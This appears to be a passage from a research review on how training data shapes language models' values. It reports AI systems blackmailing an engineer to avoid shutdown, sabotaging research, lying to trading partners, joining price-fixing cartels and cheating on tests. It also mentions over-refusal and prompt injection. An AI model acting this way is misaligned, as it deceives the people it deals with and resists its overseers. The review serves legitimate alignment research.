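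The text also affected how well the models performed other tasks. When the researchers fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, the version trained on left-wing news scored 89.9 out of 100 on hate speech against Black people, and the one trained on right-wing news scored 88.8. On hate speech against Christians, the version trained on left-wing news scored lower (87.8 versus 89.6).

These results show that training on ordinary political writing can shift a model's values. But neither model was a chatbot, and the researchers didn't turn either into one, so the experiment can't show whether the shifts would survive assistant training.

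### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

*Alignment Pretraining*, a study led by Geodesic Research, tested a narrower idea on larger models. The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model may learn from this text how AI systems behave, then behave the same way once developers tell it that it is an AI assistant. The researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

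They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Each went through 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining, and only the text about AI was meant to differ:

- The first model's data was unfiltered.
- For the second, a blocklist removed documents about AI and about menacing non-human minds such as HAL 9000. This took out 9.3 percent of the pretraining documents, which the researchers replaced by repeating some of the others.
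- For the third, they added synthetic documents about AI systems that misbehave, equal to about 1 percent of the data.
- For the fourth, they added the same amount of text about AI systems that behave well.

The researchers tested the models with 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers a choice between a well-behaved action and a misaligned one. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the system's own goals.

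The researchers based the synthetic documents on 2,671 of these questions, which came from articles and similar sources. Each question had about 2,800 documents of each kind, including news reports, textbook chapters and film plots in which an AI system faces a similar choice. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook, so that they could check whether the effect spread to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

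| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI, and the benefit extended to the textbook questions. The researchers note that their documents often show an AI system considering the bad option and rejecting it, while the filtered model's training data contained almost nothing about such choices.

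The 45 percent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time. So would a model that always picked the first option, since the researchers presented each pair of options in both orders. The unfiltered model and the model trained on stories of misbehaviour were therefore both close to chance. Guessing can't explain the 9 percent figure. The model with that rate had clearly learned which kind of action an AI system is supposed to take, although choosing it from two options is much easier than behaving well throughout a long task.

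### What remained after fine-tuning

The researchers then gave all four models the same fine-tuning, based on Olmo 3's recipe, which included some safety examples. When they also used a system prompt to instruct the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on good examples.

The model trained on stories of misbehaviour ended up better behaved than the unfiltered model. The researchers suggest that training on these stories may have made bad behaviour easier to correct with fine-tuning. An auditor who counted the portrayals of dangerous AI in the two datasets would have predicted the opposite result.

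The team also tried adding the documents only in midtraining, or only in a short extra stage after it. After fine-tuning, the models trained on good examples made misaligned choices 13.2 percent of the time when the documents appeared throughout and 15.2 percent when they appeared only in the extra stage, which used about a tenth as much synthetic text. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing model without repeating all of pretraining. Adding documents about misbehaviour late also had an effect that fine-tuning did not reverse.

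Training on the good examples lowered the models' average score across seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points. It did not protect the models from emergent misalignment. The researchers could afford only one training run for each model, so they can't say how much the results would vary by chance.

### OpenAI's follow-up

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a test of the same kind of documents on a more capable model. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They trained one on about 230,000 documents (roughly 340 million tokens) about well-behaved AI and another on the same number of documents about misbehaving AI, and they skipped this stage for the third.

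All three then went through reasoning training, first on example responses and then with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not obscure the effect of the documents.

On the two-option questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the models ranked in the expected order, with the one trained on good examples first and the one trained on misbehaviour last. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three models behaved much better than the Geodesic models.

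The order did not hold in more realistic tests. On five of seven chat tests, it made little difference whether the documents showed good or bad behaviour. On the other two, the model trained on good examples did better in a scenario that gives a model an incentive to commit blackmail, while the model trained on misbehaviour did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the third model on every chat test. The researchers therefore suggest that the documents may have helped by making alignment a more prominent subject, regardless of how the AI systems in them behaved.

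Other tests gave the models tasks to carry out as agents. Some were coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating, and others gave it a chance to falsify logs. Averaged over these tests, the three models did not differ significantly. The amount of reinforcement learning had more effect than the choice of documents.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | *Alignment Pretraining* | OpenAI |
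|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini |
| Added text | 5.5 billion tokens, or about 500 million in the late versions | 340 million tokens |
| Timing | Throughout training, or only near the end | Between pretraining and reasoning training |
| Later training | Conversations and preference pairs, some about safety | Reasoning examples and reinforcement learning, none about safety |
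| Tests | Mainly two-option questions | The same questions, plus chat and agent tests |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tests. Where both teams used the same questions, they found an effect in the same direction. The Geodesic team had no agent results for OpenAI to contradict, because its models were too weak for long tasks with tools. Most likely, the documents mainly taught both models how an AI system acts in the kinds of dilemma they describe.

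The smaller gaps on the shared questions still need explaining. The main Geodesic model trained on 16 times as many tokens of synthetic text as OpenAI's. But the late versions used only about 500 million tokens and kept most of the benefit, so quantity alone is a poor explanation. OpenAI's model had probably trained on far more ordinary text beforehand, which may have diluted the effect of the documents. It also behaved well on these questions without the added documents, which left less room for improvement.

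The effects of timing and later training are harder to assess. OpenAI suggests that documents introduced earlier in training might have a more lasting effect, and that safety training could strengthen or interfere with what the documents teach. Because so many conditions changed at once, the two studies cannot show which one mattered most. A useful next step would be to run OpenAI's chat and agent tests on a capable model trained on the documents throughout pretraining.

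### Documents about a constitution

Anthropic has reported better results with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the values and character Anthropic wants Claude to have. They added fictional stories about AI systems that behave admirably. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and they described the characters' reasoning and inner lives as well as their actions.

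The team then tested the models in fictional scenarios where an AI agent can, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. With a large enough set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories were not written to address blackmail. In a separate experiment with smaller Claude models, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

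The later training differed between the two studies, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding. Anthropic's reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, which pushed the models in the same direction as the documents, while OpenAI's rewarded success at reasoning problems. Anthropic's result therefore doesn't show that the benefit would survive a long period of training on mathematics and code.

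The companies also got similar results on blackmail. Both used versions of the same scenario, and documents about well-behaved AI helped in both cases. Blackmail may be unusually easy to influence in this way. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continues it the way stories about AI usually go. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI system in the prompt had a name other than Claude. If this explanation is right, new stories can change how the model continues such a prompt, but they would probably have less effect on a routine coding task that doesn't resemble a story.

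Anthropic has also used documents to prepare a model for later training. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, *Model Spec Midtraining* (May 2026) trained models to understand their model spec, a document that describes how a model should behave, and this improved how they generalised from the alignment training that followed. Because the method aims to change what a model learns from its fine-tuning examples, a test given before fine-tuning could miss the benefit.

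### Compassion for animals

Most developers already train their models to be honest and harmless, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of extra documents about those values. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) studied compassion for animals in *Alignment midtraining for animals* because it gets little attention in ordinary training. They generated about 3,000 documents in the style of institutional reports, many of which claimed that well-trained AI assistants come to care about other species on their own. The documents presented concern for welfare as part of competent decision-making and never told the reader to care about animals.

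The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on these documents and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They tested both on 26 questions about subjects such as farming, wildlife and research ethics. A language model judged the answers on up to 13 criteria, including whether they mentioned serious harm to animals when the question had not. The table shows the scores before and after further training on unrelated instructions.

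| Unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

In the first row, the copy trained on documents did much better than the copy trained on example answers, but it also learned from 27 times as many tokens about compassion (5.12 million versus 0.19 million). The token counts differ partly because the documents were much longer, and partly because the second copy learned only from the answers and not from the questions. The experiment compares two realistic training methods, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the document format.

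The last row shows that the advantage had disappeared after 5,000 examples unrelated to animals, partly because the document-trained copy's score fell and partly because the other copy's score rose by 11 points. Some of the score must therefore depend on how well a model answers questions in general, so a drop in the score doesn't measure lost compassion exactly.

A second comparison was better controlled. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained one model on documents about animal welfare and a control model on documents about urban density, made with the same process. The animal-welfare model scored 55.7 percent on questions about animals, and the control scored 44.8 percent. The animal documents also raised scores on questions about compassion for people, even though the documents never mentioned people, and this effect persisted after unrelated fine-tuning. The test of compassion for people had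 only 15 questions, but the result suggests that the model learned something broader than phrases about animals.

The loss after fine-tuning conflicts with *Alignment Pretraining*, where much of the benefit survived. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training may explain the difference, because they added documents to a model that was already an assistant, while the Geodesic team started from base models. But one of Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiments also started from a base model, and ordinary fine-tuning still greatly reduced its compassion scores. The amount of text may matter more, since they used a few million tokens, about a hundredth of what the Geodesic team used even in its late versions.

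### Moral reflections throughout pretraining

In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious change. They argue that current training gives a model its abilities first and adds values only superficially afterwards. They would rewrite the training text as the experience of a single narrator with consistent values. The model would learn *Moby Dick*, for instance, as a book the narrator is reading. They acknowledge that a developer would have to choose the values at the start, and that such a model might be harder to adapt to other purposes.

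Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tested a simpler version that leaves the original text in place. They wrote a constitution and had a language model use it to comment on documents from Olmo 3's pretraining data. Each comment is a first-person moral reflection, averaging 53 tokens, inserted at a random point in the document and based only on the text before it. A special token marks the change of speaker, and the same token later introduces the assistant's replies in conversations.

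The team added reflections to about 10 percent of the documents. Half of the annotated text was all the text a safety classifier had rated harmful, and the other half was a random selection of harmless text. The reflections made up only 0.55 percent of the training tokens. The researchers compared models trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, only at the end, at both times or never. The models given the reflections early and those given them late were trained on exactly the same tokens, so they differed mainly in timing.

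All the models then received the same fine-tuning. In one test, the models had to identify which of four options complied with the constitution. Another test consisted of moral dilemmas that the training data never targeted. In one dilemma, an AI system discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must choose between reporting them and keeping the drug available. The next table shows the advantage, in percentage points, of including reflections throughout pretraining.

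| Comparison | 1.7 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer risky choices than with late reflections | about 4 | 19 |
| Fewer risky choices than with no reflections | about 2 | 18 |
| Better on hard constitution questions than with late reflections | about 7 | 14 |

The larger models that saw reflections early also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the others favoured learning and creativity. But reflections at the end of pretraining worked at least as well as early ones at making models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.

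The advantage of starting early may grow with scale, as the researchers conclude, but they tested only two model sizes, and the larger model also trained on five times as much text. Both models are far smaller than those leading companies release. The results also come from the probabilities the models assigned to each option, because the models often hedged or refused when they could answer freely.

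In the main experiment, the example responses used for fine-tuning also contained first-person reflections based on the constitution. When Minder and colleagues used ordinary responses to the same prompts instead, the benefit in the dilemmas did not appear. Early reflections therefore seem to prepare a model to learn certain values from fine-tuning, so a developer who adds them but fine-tunes as usual may gain little.

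Some of what the models learned did last. In one test, the researchers removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution. Models that had seen the reflections early still cited the missing article 21 percent as often as they did with the full data, while models without reflections never cited it. In another test, the researchers trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All the models became less aligned, but those with early reflections still did better on the dilemmas and the constitution questions. The early reflections gave no such protection against jailbreaks. On one set of direct harmful requests, the success rate rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent, depending on the model. Mixing in safety examples equal to 5 percent of the chemistry data prevented most of the damage.

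The form of the reflections also mattered. In smaller experiments, models trained on neutral summaries or third-person reflections stayed close to the baseline on the constitution questions. EPFL DLAB, the laboratory behind the project, has released the reflections and the models from every stage, so other researchers can test different wordings without starting again.

The results on timing conflict with *Alignment Pretraining*, where late documents worked almost as well as early ones. The documents in that study described situations much like the test questions, so a late reminder may have been enough. The reflections never covered the dilemmas, so the model had to apply more general principles. No one has tested both kinds of text on the same model.

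### Removing harmful text

Most of the changes described so far add something to the data, but developers more often remove text. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, describes automatic filters that remove sensitive personal information and sexual and other "not safe for work" content from the pretraining data. Removing a passage on how to build a weapon can keep a model from learning the method, but a model trained on data without insults can still produce one from words it learned in other text.

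*Pretrainer’s Guide to Training Data*, which compares 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, reports a trade-off between a model's performance on standard tests and its risk of producing toxic text, depending on how developers filter the data. (Filters can also remove the writing of particular groups, as the section on whose views they remove explains.)

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found that filtering could even make a model less safe. They graded web text from 0 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful) and trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of it. In one version they kept only text graded 0. In the others they gradually added new material based on the harmful text:

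- Rephrased text covered the subjects of passages graded 1 to 3 and explained their risks.
- Refusals were dialogues, based on text graded 4 or 5, in which someone declines a harmful request and gives a reason.
- Moral education turned those dialogues into articles about why the behaviour is wrong.

The researchers gave every model the same safety training, then trained it on ordinary mathematics problems, which tends to weaken refusals. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training.

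| Pretraining data | Successful requests |
|---|---|
| All the web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Rephrased text added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |

Almost no harmful requests succeeded against any model the team tested before the mathematics training, so a test at that stage would have missed the difference. Maini and colleagues think that a model trained only on safe text never learns how to respond to harmful material. Their comparison supports this, but it doesn't rule out other explanations, since the safest text also covers a narrower range of subjects. The reductions in the last three rows come from adding text with explicit moral content, so they provide little evidence about the effect of removing text.

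Rewriting can also lose information. In one example, a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, was turned into a conversation in which a parent tells a child that everyone is equal and deserves kindness. The conversation begins by calling the postcard "from a long time ago" and leaves out the town and the year. An auditor would find more support for equality in the new text, but fewer facts about the crime.

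Tagging harmful passages during pretraining and then steering the model away from text likely to trigger the tag reduced the attack success rate to 8.4 percent. Some of this safety may come from refusing too much. When Minder and colleagues tested the finished model, it refused 33 percent of harmless requests, about twice as many as their own models of the same size. After they fine-tuned its base version on their own data, that version refused only 17 percent, but more attacks succeeded. Maini and colleagues did not find excessive refusals on a different test, so the result depends partly on which harmless requests an auditor chooses.

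*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) offers a possible reason to keep some toxic text. The researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B on different proportions of clean and toxic data. Models trained on more toxic text produced more of it at first, but they also represented toxicity more distinctly in their activations. This matters for steering because shifting a model's activations away from a direction that mixes toxicity with slang, for example, would also change harmless informal writing.

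Standard detoxification methods worked better on the models trained on more toxic text, but too much toxic data could again make toxicity harder to control. The researchers did not identify the best proportion, and it may differ for larger models. The benefit also depends on someone applying detoxification, so a developer who releases a base model without it would be better off with the cleaner data.

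### From text about AI to moral content in general

Most of the experiments on assistants varied text about AI or text in an assistant's voice. An audit usually covers a much broader range of text, such as writers' opinions on a tax or on whether children should obey their parents. There are reasons to doubt that the two kinds of text have the same effect.

Text about AI can affect an assistant's behaviour unusually directly, because developers tell the assistant that it is an AI system and the text describes what AI systems do. A columnist's opinion about parents does not describe the assistant in this way. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found evidence that the connection to AI matters. Training on documents that connected compassion for animals with AI assistants made a model more compassionate than training on documents about animal welfare that never mentioned AI.

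Two of the studies used text closer to ordinary moral writing. Feng and colleagues trained models on partisan news and Reddit posts, which express real human opinions. This shifted the models' views, but usually only a little, and the models were not later trained as assistants. The reflections in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* respond to ordinary web pages on many subjects, but they all express one set of values in the voice of the future assistant. They show the effect of adding consistent commentary, rather than of changing the balance of opinion among thousands of human writers.

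None of these experiments therefore tests the correlation that Ceron and colleagues found between models' political stances and those of their training data. If a developer removed half of the left-leaning documents from Olmo 3's data, nobody could yet say with confidence how much the finished assistant's answers would change.

A well-funded laboratory could afford a direct test. Researchers could prepare three midtraining mixes with equal amounts of text about families and schools. One would contain more writing in favour of deference to parents and teachers, one more writing against it, and one the usual balance. They would train two models on each mix, using different random seeds, then fine-tune all six in the same way and ask them for advice about, for example, a pupil who thinks a school rule is unfair.

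A full run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on one high-end graphics processor, and midtraining accounted for 9 percent of the tokens. At that rate, six midtraining runs would take about 11,000 hours, roughly half as many as one full run. If the six models gave similar advice, the researchers would still have to repeat the test with the text spread throughout pretraining, because late changes had little effect on values in Minder and colleagues' experiments.

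## Changing fine-tuning data to change a model's values

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for researchers to alter them and retrain a model several times, so we have more direct evidence about their effects than about the effects of pretraining data. Example responses can shift a model's stances within the first tenth of training. Preference pairs can shift those stances further, but only if the chosen and rejected responses express different values, which they seldom do in two widely used datasets.

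### An early demonstration with 80 texts

In 2021, Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison of OpenAI published *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*. They chose sensitive topics, such as injustice, mental health and relationships, and described the position they wanted a model to take on each. They then wrote 80 question-and-answer pairs that followed those positions, each between 40 and 340 words long, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on them.

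Human raters found that the fine-tuned models followed the positions more closely than either the original models or control models fine-tuned on neutral text. The effect grew with model size. A dataset one person could read in an afternoon can therefore change how a large model talks about values. But GPT-3 had not been through assistant training, so no other fine-tuning data could have weakened the effect of the 80 texts. The test questions also covered the same topics as the texts.

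### Following a model's stances through training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured stances at many points during fine-tuning instead of only at the end. They took 550 questions on 11 topics from PRISM, a collection of prompts by people in 75 countries. One question asks whether "we" should close the gates and stop immigration. At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through training), the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. A model's value on topic T is the average of these probabilities:

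v(T) = mean of (p_support, p_neutral, p_oppose) over all answers about T.

Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 92 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o for 93 percent of 25,000 answers.

The researchers summarised each stage of training with two numbers. Drift magnitude is the change in a stance's share between the start and end of the stage. For example, if support for immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the magnitude is 0.15. Drift time is the fraction of the training steps before the share comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest point.

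The researchers trained four base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on each of two popular sets of example responses. WildChat supplied about 256,000 examples from real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Alpaca supplied about 47,000 examples generated by an older OpenAI model. The creators of both datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to take a view on immigration.

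The same base model still took different stances depending on which dataset it was fine-tuned on. When the researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 on WildChat, the share of its answers about immigration that were neutral rose by 38 percentage points, almost all of it in the first 9 percent of training. When they trained it on Alpaca, the neutral share rose by only 1 point, while the supportive share rose by 15. Across other models and topics, WildChat also produced more neutral answers and Alpaca more supportive ones.

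### The stance profile of each dataset

Bhatia and colleagues checked whether the datasets had these leanings by using embeddings to find the training examples most similar to their test questions and having GPT-4o label the stance of each one. Of these examples, 72.3 percent were neutral in WildChat and 67 percent were supportive in Alpaca. The models' stances therefore moved in the direction the profiles would have suggested.

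However, the word "neutral" covers two different kinds of answer. In a closer look at 500 of WildChat's neutral examples, 62 percent were refusals or something similar, and only 38 percent discussed both sides. GPT-3.5 often declined to give opinions, and models trained on its conversations probably learned to do the same. An auditor who wants to know whether a dataset teaches fairness or evasiveness has to label the two kinds of answer separately.

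The average "supportive" score is also hard to interpret because the 11 topics include climate action, fair labour rights, the death penalty and racism. A dataset could score high on support by containing endorsements of fair wages or of executions. The results for individual topics are more informative.

This experiment is better evidence than the correlations in Ceron and colleagues' study because the researchers chose the data and kept the base model the same. But WildChat and Alpaca also differ in size, subject matter and which model wrote the responses. Comparing two datasets can't show which of these differences mattered most, or how far a model's stance would move if, say, 50 percent of the relevant examples were neutral instead of 72 percent.

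### Why preference training changed little

The researchers then trained the fine-tuned models on two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and the Anthropic dataset that Obi and colleagues audited. They used three methods:

- PPO trains a separate model to score responses as the raters would, then rewards the language model for answers with high scores. It also penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point.
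- DPO, introduced earlier, learns directly from the pairs and measures progress relative to the starting model.
- SimPO also learns directly from the pairs, but ignores the starting model. Its push weakens once the chosen response is more likely than the rejected one by a set margin.

The stances from the first stage mostly persisted. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes as minimal, which is accurate for many of them but not all. With SimPO on UltraFeedback, support for climate action rose by 0.27, a larger shift than the 0.15 that Alpaca produced on immigration.

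They attribute the small changes to how often the chosen and rejected responses take the same stance. They measure the difference in stance, which they call the value gap, as the distance between the two responses' stance probabilities. If the probabilities of support, neutrality and opposition are (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) for the chosen response and (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) for the rejected one, the distance is √(0² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14. If one response clearly supports the topic and the other clearly opposes it, the distance is close to its maximum of √2, or about 1.41. In both datasets, most pairs had a small gap and differed mainly in tone, length or style.

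The formula for DPO shows why this matters. For each pair, training reduces

−log σ(β(Δ_chosen − Δ_rejected)),

where each Δ is the change in a response's log-probability since the start of DPO, β is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose the model becomes more favourable to immigration, and this adds 2 to the log-probability of any response that favours it. If both responses in a pair favour immigration, both Δs rise by 2, their difference stays the same, and the model gains nothing from its new stance. If only the chosen response favours immigration, the difference grows by 2 and training reinforces the change. A dataset can therefore be full of opinions about immigration and still give a model almost no reason to change its own.

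### Widening the gap

To test this explanation, the researchers built pairs with a large gap. For 9,453 prompts, they had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write one response that supported a position and one that opposed it. They trained one set of models with the supportive response labeled as chosen, then swapped the labels and trained another set. Both versions of the training data contain the same text, so any difference between the resulting models must come from the labels or from chance.

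The table shows how much the share of the rewarded stance changed in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 that had first been trained on WildChat.

| Topic | Method | Change in support when support was chosen | Change in opposition when opposition was chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | PPO | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Abortion | DPO | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| Abortion | SimPO | +0.43 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 |
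| Immigration | DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 |
| Immigration | SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| Climate action | PPO | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| Climate action | DPO | +0.44 | +0.57 |
| Climate action | SimPO | +0.24 | +0.02 |

With DPO, a few thousand pairs were enough to turn a mostly neutral model into a firm supporter or a firm opponent of abortion.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO strengthens a stance the model already tends to express but only partly instils one it doesn't. The immigration results fit this, though the difference is small. On the other two topics, opposition rose more than support did, which doesn't fit the conclusion well. One reason may be that the model's responses already supported climate action fairly often, which left less room for support to rise.

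The differences between methods are also less certain than they look. The researchers attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for moving away from the starting model, and found larger changes when they weakened the penalty. But the reported learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) for DPO was 20 times the rate for PPO and SimPO, which may explain some of DPO's apparent strength.

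A large gap did not always work as intended. On racism, DPO reduced the share of supportive answers by 0.07 even when the chosen responses were meant to be the supportive ones. An auditor should check the text of the generated pairs and test the trained model rather than rely on the instructions that produced the pairs.

The study covers stances on political and social questions. A dataset with no gap on those questions can still have a wide gap on other values. The Dolci preference pairs, for example, made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. An auditor therefore has to measure the gap separately for each value in the scheme.

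### Building a dataset from Islamic ethics

Bhatia and colleagues found stances that nobody had intended to teach. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) instead chose the values first and wrote data to teach them. Their framework draws on Islamic ethics, theology and law. It doesn't prescribe an answer to every question, but it calls for responses that separate facts from moral judgements, say where scholars agree and where they legitimately differ, and leave room for personal choice where the tradition does. It can also call for responses that question assumptions in the prompt, such as a particular idea of autonomy or harm.

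Seven experts worked on the data for about a year in three teams, each led by a senior scholar. They began by looking for questions that existing models answered badly. For each question, an expert saw responses from three models side by side and rated each one great, acceptable or unacceptable. The teams kept a question only if at least one response was unacceptable. An expert then wrote a better response, edited one of the models' responses or adapted material from scholarly sources. About a fifth of the final responses were unedited model responses.

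Members of each team reviewed their own team's responses, and the leaders periodically reviewed the other teams' work. The experts dropped the few examples they could not agree on. A language model flagged unclear or incomplete responses for another look. A model also corrected grammar and translated every example between Arabic and English. Translation can distort scripture, so software searched for verses from the Qur'an and sayings of the Prophet and replaced them with verified text. Team members checked 50 translated examples from each team.

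This produced 2,782 example responses. Classified by prompt, 42 percent were on theological and religious questions, and the rest were on subjects such as politics, medicine, gender and finance. The experts' ratings also produced 5,386 preference pairs with little extra work, since each unacceptable response could serve as the rejected response in a pair. In 91 percent of the pairs, the chosen response came from an expert.

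### What the examples and the pairs each contributed

Sencar and colleagues trained three versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. They trained the baseline on about 2.9 million ordinary examples, then on about 190,000 ordinary preference pairs. For the second version they added the experts' examples, and for the third they added both the experts' examples and their preference pairs. The three team leaders then compared the models' answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model had written each answer. The percentages below are shares of about 450 judgements per comparison.

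| Comparison | First model better | Second model better | Tie | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline and examples only | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| Baseline and examples plus pairs | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
| Examples only and examples plus pairs | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

The examples made up only about 0.1 percent of the first stage, yet the model trained on them won more than three times as often as the baseline. The pairs made up nearly 3 percent of their stage but added little. The advantage in the last row was not statistically significant (p = 0.17).

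This fits the finding in *Value Drifts* that example responses account for most of the change in a model's values, but the reason may be different. The experts' pairs probably had a clear value gap, because an expert had found the rejected responses unacceptable. However, most of the chosen responses were already in the example data, so the model had learned from them before it was trained on the pairs. The experiment doesn't show how much the pairs alone would have changed the model's values.

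The size of the examples' effect is also uncertain. The judges had helped write the framework and the data, and they agreed about individual answers little more often than chance (Fleiss's kappa was 0.18 for the first comparison and 0.04 for the last). All three preferred the model trained on the examples overall, but it won 80 percent of judgements on one team's questions and 33 percent on another's.

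Length is another possible explanation. The model trained on the examples wrote 340 words on average and the baseline 152, and the longer answer was more likely to win. Sencar and colleagues point out that the framework requires context and an account of scholarly disagreement, which take space. That is reasonable, but a judge might also prefer a longer answer that follows the framework no better. A control model trained on equally long answers from outside the framework would help show how much of the preference is due to length. Length can't explain the result of the comparison between examples alone and examples plus pairs, because those two models' answers were almost the same length.

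The training had little effect on the models' general abilities or on their scores on a test of Islamic knowledge (74.2 for the baseline and 74.0 for both other models). If the judges' preferences reflect a real change, the change was more in how the model reasoned about and presented an issue than in what it knew.

### The training that Anthropic removed

A developer may also find that training for a useful skill has changed a model's values. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that Anthropic had trained the previous model, Claude Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, such as dishonest trading partners. Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and dropped it for Opus 4.8.

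The effects showed up in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, finding suppliers by email, negotiating with them and setting prices. Its score is its final bank balance.

| Setting | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Maximum effort | $10,937 | $2,992 |

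Opus 4.8 did not show the same misaligned behaviour, but it made less money. Anthropic says the model earned less because it fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals. In May 2026, the company was working on new training to improve business skills without the dishonesty.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives a similar account, but reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price-fixing cartels, though less often than earlier models. It also notes that Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview had behaved deceptively in the simulation. Unless those models had received similar training, something else can cause the behaviour too.

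The system card doesn't explain how Anthropic traced the dishonesty to this training, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence is. Comparing the two models doesn't show whether the training was the cause, because they differ in other ways. For instance, Anthropic says in its launch announcement that Opus 4.8 is about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to let flaws in its own code pass without comment, but doesn't connect this to the removed training.

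The removal may also have made Opus 4.8 more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Opus 4.8 was somewhat more vulnerable to these attacks than Opus 4.7. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on the card, suggests that the lack of practice against adversarial agents may be the cause. This is plausible, since scams and prompt injections both exploit a model's trust in what it reads, but the card itself doesn't make the connection.

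The card refers to "training environments", which usually means tasks that a model practises under reinforcement learning. If so, an auditor may have had no fixed set of responses to read before training, and would have had to examine the tasks and what they rewarded. If a task rewards profit without checking whether the model lied to a supplier, the dishonesty may appear only in the responses the model writes during training.

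### Remedies for a problem dataset

Removing the whole dataset is the simplest remedy, and the Opus case is the clearest example of its downside. Removing everything makes sense when the data teaches little that the developer needs, or when nobody can tell which part causes the harm.

A developer who can identify the harmful part may prefer to remove only that. Bhalla and colleagues tested a fine-grained version of this and several alternatives. They planted five traits in Llama 3.1 8B by rewriting the responses to 5 percent of the prompts in the example data and creating new pairs for 5 percent of the prompts in the preference data. The traits included cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and avoidance of conflict. They then tried to stop the preference training from strengthening each trait. Removing the individual tokens that expressed a trait was less reliable than the other methods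 when the trait was spread through a whole response. Overconfidence, for instance, may lie in what an answer leaves out as much as in words such as "certainly".

Removing whole examples avoids that problem, but Chen and colleagues found no clear benefit from it in open-ended tests. Removing only some of the bad examples can also give false reassurance, because the rest may still cause misbehaviour on similar questions, as the poisonous fish recipes did.

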